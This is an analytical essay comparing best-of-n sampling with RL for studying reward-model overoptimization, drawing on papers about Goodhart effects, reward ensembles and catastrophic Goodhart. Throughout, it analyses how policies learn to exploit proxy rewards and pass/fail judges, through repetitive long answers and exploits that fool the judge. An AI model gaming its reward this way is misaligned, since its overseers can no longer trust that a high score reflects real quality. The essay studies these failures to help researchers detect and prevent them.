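Plotted against the proxy score, the curves look much more alike. Early on, RL needs a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so its gap between proxy and gold is wider, but it later peaks at a higher gold reward. Best-of-n results would give a roughly correct proxy score at which to stop RL, but a badly wrong KL divergence.

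In RL without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Going from d = 3 to d = 4 therefore takes about a third more training steps in RL, while in best-of-n it takes about a thousand times as many samples.

KL divergence also counts changes that have nothing to do with reward. Suppose the starting policy opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and training drifts until the policy opens every answer that way. That change alone adds about 4.6 nats, as much as best-of-270, even if the word affects neither reward model's scores. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. For example, a policy that moves 10 nats away on one prompt in a thousand, and not at all on the others, has an average KL divergence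 of 0.01 nats.

Best-of-n has no such drift, because it reweights answers only by their proxy ranking, so two answers with nearly equal proxy scores keep their relative probabilities. All of its KL divergence comes from favoring higher-ranked answers. This is why best-of-n is close to the best policy under a KL limit, and why curves plotted against KL divergence make it look better than it should next to PPO.

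On any one prompt, best-of-n answers with a given proxy score have, on average, the same gold reward as base-model answers with that score. RL can make some of those answers common and others rare. If the ones it makes common are worse than usual for their score, the gap between proxy and gold widens, as it did early in the PPO runs. If RL later finds answers that are better than usual for their score, its gold reward can peak higher than best-of-n's. This explanation would fit the curves, but averages over prompts can't confirm it.

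Within a single method, KL divergence is a good measure of optimization. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, the larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. They tested only these two policy sizes.

Comparisons across methods also depend on how researchers estimate KL divergence. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and used the log n formula for best-of-n. For PPO they averaged half the square of the log-ratio between the trained and starting policies, because the ordinary estimate, which averages the log-ratio itself, is noisy and can come out negative. An answer that is $e^{10}$ times likelier under the trained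 policy contributes 10 nats to the ordinary estimate but 50 to theirs. Most of their PPO runs stayed below 150 on this scale and their best-of-n runs stopped at 8.4 nats. Because the two numbers were calculated differently, their ratio doesn't measure how much harder PPO optimized.

### Why the KL penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting policy, but at a given KL divergence, runs with and without a penalty had the same gold reward. Leo Gao explained on an online forum that any point on the gold curve "could be reached using only early stopping".

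With a penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence, as theory would predict, because the penalty pushes the policy toward the tilted distribution. But moving closer to this theoretical optimum, and in that sense closer to best-of-n, brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between proxy and gold reward grew.

One reader pointed out that the penalized and early-stopped runs must then have learned different policies that the gold model happened to score alike. leogao had no firm explanation, but guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence, and that those extra steps exploit the proxy in some further way. He was less sure of this result than of the others. It had appeared in other environments, but not with some other hyperparameters.

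PPO also restrains optimization by limiting the size of each update. Gao and colleagues observed that this indirect limit appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they say they don't know why. Best-of-n has no equivalent of either setting, so using it as a stand-in for PPO can't show how the choice between them would change the result.

### What kind of failure the curves capture

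Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients using a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

The mildest kind, regressional Goodhart, comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. An answer with proxy score c then has an expected gold reward of

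$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1. The expected gold reward still rises with the proxy score, so this kind of noise can flatten the gold curve but can't make it turn down.

The gold curves did turn down, so another effect was involved. Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves the answers outside the range of the proxy's training data, as can happen with answer length. They link this effect to b, which falls as proxies get larger and presumably more robust. They link regressional Goodhart to the difference between a and the steeper slope of the proxy score. Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy rewards something that merely accompanies quality, and in these experiments it would look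 much like noise.

One forum reader doubted that the effects could separate so neatly into two coefficients. leogao replied that the part due to independent noise can be separated, and agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

If the reading is right, it matters for RL runs that retrain the reward model along the way. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, adds

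$$b\,d\,\log k$$

to the final gold reward. They assume that the coefficients stay the same at every stage and that the distances d add up. In the invented example, four stages would raise the gold reward at the distance of RL's old peak from 1.07 to about 2.5. The new peak would be four times as far out, with a gold reward of about 4.3. The gain comes entirely from b, so retraining would reduce the extremal failures and leave the noise alone. They didn't test this prediction, and best-of-n on a fixed base model can't test it, because there is no moving policy for the new reward model to follow.

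The last kind, adversarial Goodhart, occurs when a policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to do this, so they expected no effect from it in their curves. They warn that the formulas may break down, perhaps abruptly, for models strong enough to do it, and they advise caution in extrapolating. This limits the evidence from both methods, since neither the RL runs nor the best-of-n samples contained such manipulation.

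The gold model also limits what the curves can show. It belongs to the same family as the proxies, so it probably shares some of their errors, and an answer that both wrongly score highly counts as a success. Even a proxy that matched the gold model perfectly would miss any difference between what raters chose and what people actually wanted. The experimenters did see visually similar curves in the WebGPT setting, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on one set of prompts.

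### A fix that worked better for best-of-n than for PPO

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with publicly available components. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion, and their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. Both best-of-n and PPO showed the same trends as in the original experiment. In the best-of-n runs, overoptimization was greater with smaller proxies and with less training data.

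But with clean labels, Coste and colleagues had trouble seeing any overoptimization from best-of-n at the values of n they could run, so they drew those curves using proxies trained with a quarter of the labels flipped. They stopped at n = 12,500, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. An experiment that runs only best-of-n can therefore miss overoptimization because it stopped at too small an n.

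They mainly wanted to prevent overoptimization. They trained five copies of each proxy with different random seeds and combined the scores in one of three ways: the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the five. The last two are conservative because an answer has to do reasonably well with every copy. With best-of-n, the conservative combinations removed overoptimization completely. With PPO, they only reduced it, and removing it also took a small KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01). A KL penalty alone had to be twenty times larger to remove overoptimization, and it lowered gold reward a lot.

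The way the reward models were combined also mattered more under one method than the other. The table gives the share of prompts on which the gold model scored the ensemble's answer above the answer from a single reward model, with 25% of labels flipped.

| Proxy size and combination | Best-of-12,500 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million, average | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| 7 million, disagreement penalty | 61.3% | 59.0% |
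| 1.3 billion, average | 72.3% | 56.2% |
| 1.3 billion, disagreement penalty | 73.8% | 63.1% |

With the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the disagreement penalty beats the plain average by only 1.5 points under best-of-n, but by about 7 points under PPO. With the smallest proxies, the plain average beats single reward models under best-of-n but does no better than chance against them under PPO. The disagreement penalty comes out ahead under both methods in all these cases, so a researcher who used best-of-n only to pick the better remedy would have chosen correctly but overestimated how well it works.

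Best-of-n and PPO answers went wrong in different ways. For a question about the airport closest to Seattle, the best-of-n answer from a single reward model named the right airport but added an irrelevant claim about direct flights from San Francisco. The PPO answer also named the right airport, then repeated that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines until the text ended. Coste and colleagues take the long, repetitive PPO answers as a sign that the reward model had learned to favour length regardless of content. The best-of-n answers were shorter, and their faults were factual errors.

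PPO had probably optimized harder in these runs, which could explain much of the difference. There may be no practical way to apply as much optimization with best-of-n. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compared RL checkpoints with an early checkpoint from the same run on writing programs to draw images. It estimated from fitted lines that best-of-n from the early checkpoint would need between a million and 100 million samples to match the later ones, or roughly 13 to 17 nats. The same paper quotes earlier work on mathematics where 100 to 1,000 samples were enough. These experiments measured ability, not overoptimization, and the large numbers are extrapolations, but they suggest that the n needed to match RL varies by several orders of magnitude between tasks.

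### Ranking reward models with best-of-n

Best-of-n could still help a developer choose among reward models. A developer with ten candidates may only need to know which one will give the best policy, not where gold reward will peak during RL. If best-of-n ranked the candidates in the same order as RL, it would save nine training runs.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested a version of this against human votes. They sampled 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. For each reward model, they plotted how often its highest-scoring answer among K was correct, for K up to 32. On the coding problems, many reward models did worse as K grew, which is overoptimization at very small n.

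They then used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, put the copies on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and collected 12,190 votes. Scores taken from the best-of-K curves correlated with the votes, but a simpler measure, how often the reward model agreed with human choices between two answers, correlated better. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the original model, though well within the margin of error.

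This is a weak test of best-of-n as a stand-in for RL, for two reasons. First, Frick and colleagues trained with DPO, which doesn't sample from the changing policy, and they acknowledge that the curves might be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization. Second, the preferred answer in each training pair was the reward model's top choice among 16 samples from the original model, so the training was close to imitating best-of-16, which should have favoured the best-of-K curves.

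They also argue, citing Gao and colleagues, that sampling 32 answers moves the distribution about as far as PPO does. This seems to overstate the shift from sampling. Best-of-32 has a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats, while OpenAI reports around 10 for typical RL runs before the true objective starts to fall.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report a similar difference between the methods in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark that mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four. Benchmark scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results, but Malik and colleagues describe them more cautiously as a "helpful signal" for PPO. They found that in RL, a reward model built from a different model family than the policy can do significantly worse, so the reward model with the highest benchmark score may not produce the best trained policy.

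Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same data, flipping a different fraction of the labels for each, and optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each one, with best-of-n and with PPO without a KL penalty. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated how much of the gain from optimizing the gold model directly remained when they optimized the proxy instead.

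A proxy's accuracy on a standard benchmark predicted this outcome better for best-of-n (a rank correlation of 0.75) than for PPO (0.61). Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to best-of-n being a more local and stable method. But when the answers in the accuracy test came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, accuracy predicted the outcome about equally well for both methods (0.64 and 0.65).

The most useful accuracy tests also differed between the two methods. For best-of-n, they compared middling answers with poor ones, while for PPO they compared very good answers with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further up the gold ranking, so the proxy's judgments among the best answers matter more. A proxy that makes its mistakes mainly near the top could therefore look fine in a best-of-n experiment and still mislead RL.

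The two methods differ most in their results by type of prompt. Under best-of-n, a proxy's accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted the outcome on those prompts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61, but under PPO the correlation was 0.15. Wen and colleagues think that different types of prompt may influence one another during PPO. All the prompts update the same weights, so a proxy's errors on chat prompts could change how the policy answers mathematics questions. Best-of-n handles each prompt separately, so an error on one prompt can't affect the answer to another.

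## The case against: limits built into selection

People who doubt that best-of-n can stand in for RL often point to the base model's support, the set of answers it gives with non-zero probability. Best-of-n only selects among answers sampled from the base model, so it can't leave this set. RL changes the model, so they argue that it can reach answers that selection never could.

The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A language model uses a softmax function to turn its scores for all possible tokens into probabilities. The function exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so every string of tokens has a nonzero probability, including pages of gibberish.

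Neither best-of-n nor ideal KL-regularized RL can produce an output that has zero probability under the base model. Best-of-n selects from the base model's samples, and the tilted distribution that KL-regularized RL ideally reaches only rescales the base model's probabilities. Support alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two methods.

The argument does work when the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, which adds a limit that the model itself doesn't have. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, a token with a probability of 1% will often fall outside that set, and then best-of-n can't produce an answer that needs it, however large n is. An RL run with the same sampler starts with the same limit, but an update that raises the token's probability can bring it inside the set.

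Without truncation, an answer with a probability of $10^{-30}$ is in the support but out of reach for any practical n. The first steps of RL can't reach it either, because RL learns only from answers it samples, though training can sometimes reach such answers in stages. The more useful criticisms concern how much selection can raise an answer's probability, and on what basis.

### No answer becomes more than n times as likely

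With distinct rewards, best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as likely. The same cap holds when rewards tie, because best-of-n can return an answer only if it appears among the n draws. If the answer has probability p under the base model, then

$$\pi_n(y) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np$$

The bound also holds for a group of answers, such as all those that use a particular exploit. Beirami and colleagues use the middle expression to bound the KL divergence of best-of-n.

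KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so a policy under a KL limit can make one rare answer far more likely if it leaves the probabilities of nearly all other answers unchanged. Best-of-n instead limits the log-ratio of every answer to at most log n.

Take an exploit that the base model uses once in a million answers. Best-of-1,000 returns it at most 0.1% of the time, and has a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats. Now consider a policy that uses the exploit in a share w of its answers and scales everything else down in proportion. Its KL divergence is

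$$w\log\frac{w}{p} + (1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-p}$$

Suppose a base model uses an exploit in one answer out of a million, and the reward model scores that exploit above every other answer. Best-of-n with 1,000 draws would use it in about one answer out of a thousand, at a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats from the base model. At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning could produce a policy that uses the exploit in about 48% of answers. Best-of-n would need about 650,000 draws to match that rate, which would raise its KL divergence to roughly 12.4 nats.

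The exploit's score determines whether RL has an incentive to use its KL divergence this way. The table shows how often each method would use the exploit at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, assuming that the scores of ordinary answers are normally distributed and every use of the exploit gets the same score.

| Exploit's score, in standard deviations above average | Best-of-1,000 | Best policy under the KL limit |
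|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 43% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 47% |

The best of 1,000 ordinary samples scores about 3.2 standard deviations above average. An exploit that scores slightly more than that makes little difference to the comparison between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. One that scores far more takes over the optimal policy, yet best-of-n gives almost no sign of it. If the exploit appears once in a million samples, an experiment that runs best-of-1,000 on 1,000 prompts would return it once on average, and more than a third of such experiments wouldn't return it at all.

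### Only the ranking counts

The best-of-n column in that table barely changes because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. Once an answer ranks first, making its score a hundred times larger does not affect which answer is selected.

Best-of-n selection depends only on how the reward model ranks the samples. This is convenient for an experimenter but makes it harder to predict what RL would do, since RL responds to the size of the scores. The difference is greatest when the reward model occasionally gives a score that is far too high.

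Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this case. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. Everything depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t>0$$

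Normal and exponential distributions fail this test and are light-tailed, while power laws, such as one where the chance of exceeding $x$ falls like $1/x^3$, pass it.

Their first theorem says that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε above zero, some distribution has an average score above M and a KL divergence below ε. The proof builds one. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities on either side. The average score rises by at least c, since an extra share of about c/t of the answers now scores more than t. The KL divergence is roughly

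$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so this goes to zero as the threshold rises.

As an invented example of how extreme this is, suppose the chance of scoring above x is $1/x^3$ for x of at least 1, which gives an average score of 1.5, and suppose c = 10.

| Threshold | Base chance of exceeding it | New chance | New average score | KL divergence (nats) |
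|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

Best-of-2 raises the average score from 1.5 to only 1.8, at a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. Best-of-1,000 reaches about 13.5 at 5.9 nats, which is still less than the policy in the last row scores with almost no KL divergence. That policy makes some answers ten trillion times as likely as before. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, so no feasible n allows such an increase.

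Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models that write one token at a time and receive a score at the end. They show that if true value is light-tailed, its average can't rise much when the KL divergence is close to zero. So if the heavy tail comes from the error, some policies have an enormous proxy reward but a true value no better than the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

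One argument for best-of-n is that it approximates the best policy under a KL limit. If scores are unbounded and heavy-tailed, no such policy exists, because the sum that normalizes the tilted distribution is infinite. The convergence theorem of Yang and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes a bounded reward.

Selection is still vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues also analyze a procedure that samples only from answers scoring above a threshold, which is close to what best-of-n does. If the errors are independent and heavy-tailed (under a slightly stronger definition) and true value has a much lighter tail, the average true value falls back to the base model's as the threshold rises, because an extreme score is then nearly always the result of one extreme error. If the errors have a light enough tail, as in a normal distribution, and true value has no upper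 bound, the average true value grows without limit. Best-of-n could therefore show, at a large enough n, that extreme scores no longer indicate better answers, but not how little KL divergence a trained policy would need to exploit those scores.

### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 answers written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except for those the larger model gave to random tokens, which were ambiguous. Overall, the researchers judged the evidence consistent with light tails.

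Sampling reveals little about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the policies in the theorem rely on events far rarer than that. The experiments therefore also used an optimizer to search for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own answers, but Llama gave it a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that used it in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13.4 nats from the base model, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. Ordinary selection raises the average score far more at the same KL divergence.

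This is decent evidence about two reward models that are now several years old. Kwa and colleagues note that they couldn't search all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and that other sources of reward may behave differently. Trading profit, for example, has heavy tails. Developers can clip it to a fixed range, but an agent trained that way has no incentive to avoid very large losses.

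The theorem also proves only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. If an answer turns up once in a billion samples, a run that draws a few million will probably never see it and so can't reinforce it. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together than reward is to become huge while KL divergence stays near zero. They are more worried about runs that hold KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the policy in such a run is using an exploit, it can earn more reward by making the exploit more severe and letting its other answers get worse than by using the exploit less often.

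Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that stronger selection will keep raising true value, because errors can depend on quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 for answers whose true value is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from answers in that middle range with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give zero as the limit of the average true value under strong selection. A direct calculation gives 1, the top of that range, but either way the average stops rising. They suspect that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization although reward models appear to be light-tailed.

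### A perfect ranking can still train slowly

The size of the differences between scores also matters when the scores are too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. It proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, because if the proxy and gold rewards rank the n draws identically, the draw with the highest proxy reward also has the highest gold reward.

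RL has no such guarantee. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Each update depends on how far an answer's score is above or below the average, so the updates are then very small. Razin and colleagues measure this with the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers. They prove that the time RL needs to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. Dividing all the scores by 100 reduces the variance by a factor of 10,000 and makes this minimum time about 21 times longer.

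They then show that, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model only has to score one good answer much higher than all the others. Even then, the bound on training time grows as that answer gets rarer under the starting policy.

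One experiment used RL to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model against several reward models, with a larger public reward model as the gold reward. One of the proxies was the gold reward with its scores moved closer together and the ranking unchanged. Best-of-n gives the same result with this proxy as with the gold reward, because both pick the same answer from any set of samples. Under RL, however, gold reward rose much more slowly with this proxy than with less accurate reward models.

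| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the starting policy's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, only from the starting policy's answers | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Learned, only from answers in a public dataset | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Gold reward | 100% | 0.256 |
| Gold reward, scores moved closer together | 100% | 0.111 |

In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a learned proxy beat training on the gold reward. After one pass, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting policy's answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the reward models included the deliberately squeezed one. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gold reward best, with a correlation of 0.94.

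Multiplying the scores by a constant may not fix this problem. Razin and colleagues had already put all the reward models on a common scale, and further scaling didn't change the pattern in preliminary experiments. They suggest that scaling amplifies the noise in each update along with the signal.

A second experiment used four public reward models to train several starting policies, and no reward model was best for all of them. The one with the highest variance raised the proxy reward most in every case, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise accordingly.

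These results are more about speed than about where training ends up. The runs lasted six passes through the data, and with longer training on a less accurate proxy, the gold reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold reward with less movement from the starting policy. So accuracy matters for both methods when results are plotted against KL divergence. A developer who used best-of-n to choose a reward model for a short RL run could still choose badly, because best-of-n doesn't measure how quickly the policy will learn.

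### Pass/fail judges

With a judge that returns only pass or fail, every passing answer ties for first place. Best-of-n then returns a random passing answer if it has drawn one. As n grows, its output approaches the base model's mix of passing answers.

Suppose 16% of the base model's answers to a prompt are correct, and the judge passes all of them. Another 1% use an exploit, and the judge wrongly passes 60% of those. The judge fails everything else. Out of 1,000 answers, 160 correct ones and 6 exploits pass, so exploits make up 3.6% of passing answers.

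| n | Correct answers returned | Exploits returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 50% | 2.1% |
| 16 | 91% | 3.4% |
| 64 | 96% | 3.6% |

Beyond this, more draws change nothing. Whatever n is, best-of-n returns passing exploits and correct answers at odds of 6 to 160.

The 3.6% figure depends on the prompt having these rates. If the base model solves a fifth of prompts 80% of the time and never solves the others, its average is still 16%. But on the prompts it can't solve, the only passing answers are exploits, and best-of-n returns one almost every time once n is around 1,000. An estimate based on average rates can therefore badly understate how much hacking best-of-n will produce.

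RL can go much further than best-of-n on a single prompt. A policy that always gives a passing exploit earns the same full reward as one that always answers correctly. The exploiting policy is −log 0.006, or about 5.1 nats, from the base model, well within the roughly 10 nats that OpenAI reported for typical RL runs. Without a KL penalty, the reward does not favor the correct policy over the exploiting one.

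The outcome then depends on whether the updates strengthen exploits or correct answers faster. Correct answers to different prompts may have little in common, while one trick that fools the judge can work on many prompts, so learning it on one raises its probability on the others. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of exploits against correct answers by 1.1. After about 83 updates, the odds would have risen from 6:160 to 99:1. The false-positive rate can also change, because some versions of the exploit pass more often than others and RL reinforces those.

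Exploits won't inevitably take over. If the judge passed every exploit at random 60% of the time, however the policy worded it, an exploit would earn 0.6 on average and a correct answer would earn 1. RL would then favor correct answers on any prompt where it can find them.

### When the two methods stay close

Defenders of substituting best-of-n for RL can reply that these examples rely on huge rewards or unrestrained training, and that the two methods behave similarly when KL budgets are moderate and rewards are bounded. This is right under certain conditions.

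If all rewards lie in a range of width B, the tilted distribution multiplies an answer's probability by at most $e^{\beta B}$. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 5, no answer can become more than about 148 times as likely, so an exploit that starts as one in a million answers stays below 0.015% of them. A strong penalty on a bounded reward therefore caps the increase in the same way that best-of-n does.

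Under a weaker penalty, how often the optimal policy uses the exploit depends on how close ordinary answers come to the maximum score. Suppose their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the exploit scores exactly 1. At 5.9 nats, the optimal policy uses the exploit in about 0.1% of its answers, the same as best-of-1,000. If ordinary answers instead score only between 0 and 0.5, the optimal policy uses the exploit about 42% of the time at the same KL divergence, even though the reward has the same bounds. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that best-of-n and the tilted distribution match exactly for a reward distribution with most scores crowded just below a ceiling, where tilting makes the top answers exactly n times as likely.

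A small KL budget does little by itself to limit rare exploits. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats from the base model, and it uses an exploit found in one in a million base-model answers at most 0.0016% of the time. Another policy with the same KL divergence can use that exploit in up to 17% of its answers if the reward for it is large enough.

The reply is stronger for pass/fail rewards with fixed verdicts, because best-of-n and the tilted distribution are then the same on any one prompt if they have the same KL divergence. Both raise the probability of every passing answer by one common factor and lower that of every failing answer by another. In the example above, best-of-16 is the tilted distribution with β of about 4.5. The tilted distribution therefore also levels off at 3.6% exploits, and a run that goes past this has departed from the KL-regularized optimum.

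An experimenter can check part of this before trusting a best-of-n result. A search like the one Kwa and colleagues ran would show whether any answer scores far above the best-of-n winners, and the base model's probability of giving that answer would show how much KL divergence is needed to make the answer common. This check would not show whether the training run will stay near the tilted distribution. Staying near it requires a KL penalty or something that works like one, and nearly all of the PPO runs behind Gao and colleagues' curves had no KL penalty.

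## How step-by-step training can reach what sampling misses

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, and RL can go far past that. This is partly because RL applies mild selection repeatedly, and many mild selections add up to one very strong one. The rest of the difference comes from learning, because each batch of answers changes the model that produces the next batch.

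### Many mild selections equal one strong one

Suppose a model has learned to reproduce best-of-4 perfectly, so that one answer from it has the same distribution as the best of four answers from the base model. If we draw four answers from this model and keep the best, the result has the same distribution as best-of-16 from the base model, because each of the four is distributed like the best of four base-model answers.

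Best-of-n raises the reward's cumulative distribution, F(y), to the power n. Each further round does the same again, so after k rounds it is

$$\big(\cdots(F(y)^n)^n\cdots\big)^n = F(y)^{\,n^k}$$

which is the cumulative distribution for best-of-$n^k$. Ten exact rounds of best-of-4 therefore equal best-of-1,048,576, with a KL divergence of about 12.9 nats. Direct sampling would need over a million answers per prompt. The ten rounds draw four each, or 40 in total.

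The table follows an exploit that the base model uses once in a million answers and that the reward model ranks above everything else.

| Exact rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n | KL divergence (nats) | Share of answers using the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.0004% |
| 4 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.026% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 10.1 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 12.9 | 65% |

No single round makes the exploit more than four times as likely, yet ten rounds take it from one in a million to almost two thirds of all answers. The 10 nats that OpenAI reported for typical RL runs correspond to eight rounds. So part of RL's apparent special power is that it achieves the effect of a very large n with far less sampling. An experimenter who drew enough samples could in principle see the same thing with best-of-n.

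The identity holds only if the model imitates each round perfectly, including the parts of the distribution that were never sampled. After one round, the model should use the exploit in four answers out of a million. A few thousand winning answers will almost certainly include no example of it, so nothing in the training data shows that the exploit should become four times as likely. A real model has to generalize from the winning answers in its training data, and it may raise the exploit's probability by too little or too much.

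### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this identity in *BOND*, short for best-of-n distillation. Distillation means training a model to reproduce the output of a procedure that takes more compute. Here the model learns to imitate best-of-n applied to an "anchor", which starts as the base model. The anchor moves forward as the model improves, so n can stay as small as 2.

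The method combines two kinds of update. One makes the winners of each selection more probable, as in ordinary supervised learning. The other is an RL update on the model's own answers, with log F(y) as the reward. An answer at the median gets −0.69, one at the bottom 1% gets −4.6, and the best possible answer gets 0. Sessa and colleagues show that, when answers don't tie, best-of-n is the exact optimum of KL-regularized RL with this reward and a penalty coefficient of 1/(n−1). Like best-of-n, the reward depends only on how the answers rank. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method more robust to reward hacking, but their training curves show only the proxy reward and the KL divergence, so the curves can't confirm it.

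One experiment trained a summarization model against a reward model that judges whether a summary follows from its article. Some runs imitated best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 of the fixed base model, and others imitated best-of-2 or best-of-4 of an anchor that moved every 1,000 steps. With the fixed base model, the reward leveled off, soonest for the smallest n. With the moving anchor, it kept rising. At a given KL divergence, all the runs scored about equally well on the proxy reward. The identity predicts this result, which is decent evidence that adaptive training can follow the best-of-n curve for the proxy reward when it is designed to.

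Ordinary RL doesn't follow that curve as closely. Sessa and colleagues compared a best-of-2 version of their method with REINFORCE, a standard RL algorithm, on Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their method earned more reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did at any of four penalty strengths. Their method's KL divergence also grew linearly during training. Repeating best-of-n exactly would also produce linear growth, since each round adds about log n nats once the equivalent n is large. In unpenalized PPO, by contrast, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

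Even their own method sometimes moved the model further than it needed to. When the anchor jumped every 50 steps instead of moving a little at each step, the reward rose just as fast but the KL divergence was much larger. If the imitation were perfect, two runs with the same reward would also have the same KL divergence, so the extra divergence came from imitation errors.

### How learning combines separate discoveries

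One researcher used best-of-n with a deliberately misleading reward model to select mathematical reasoning, and later warned in a forum post that "Best-of-n doesn't capture the dynamics of real training processes". An invented example shows how those dynamics can matter.

Suppose an exploit requires three unusual choices, such as opening a particular file, copying a value from it, and printing that value in a certain format. The base model makes each choice in 1% of its answers, independently of the others, so all three occur together in one answer in a million. The RL run samples 16 answers to each of 48 prompts per step, which gives 768 answers per step, or 76,800 over 100 steps.

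If only the complete exploit earns a reward, the chance that it appears at least once in those 76,800 answers is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{76{,}800} \approx 7.4\%$$

Best-of-76,800 has the same chance of finding the exploit. A single appearance may not be enough for RL to learn it. Even if the resulting update made the exploit ten times as likely, it would then appear only about once in 130 further steps. So RL probably misses this exploit too, and the best-of-n result would not be misleading.

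Now suppose each choice earns a third of the reward. The first batch contains about eight answers with each choice, so RL can start making all three more likely straight away. The table assumes that every update multiplies the odds of each choice by 1.1 and that the choices stay independent.

| Updates | Each choice | All three together | Complete exploits expected per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.0008 |
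| 24 | 9% | 0.07% | 0.6 |
| 48 | 49% | 12% | 93 |
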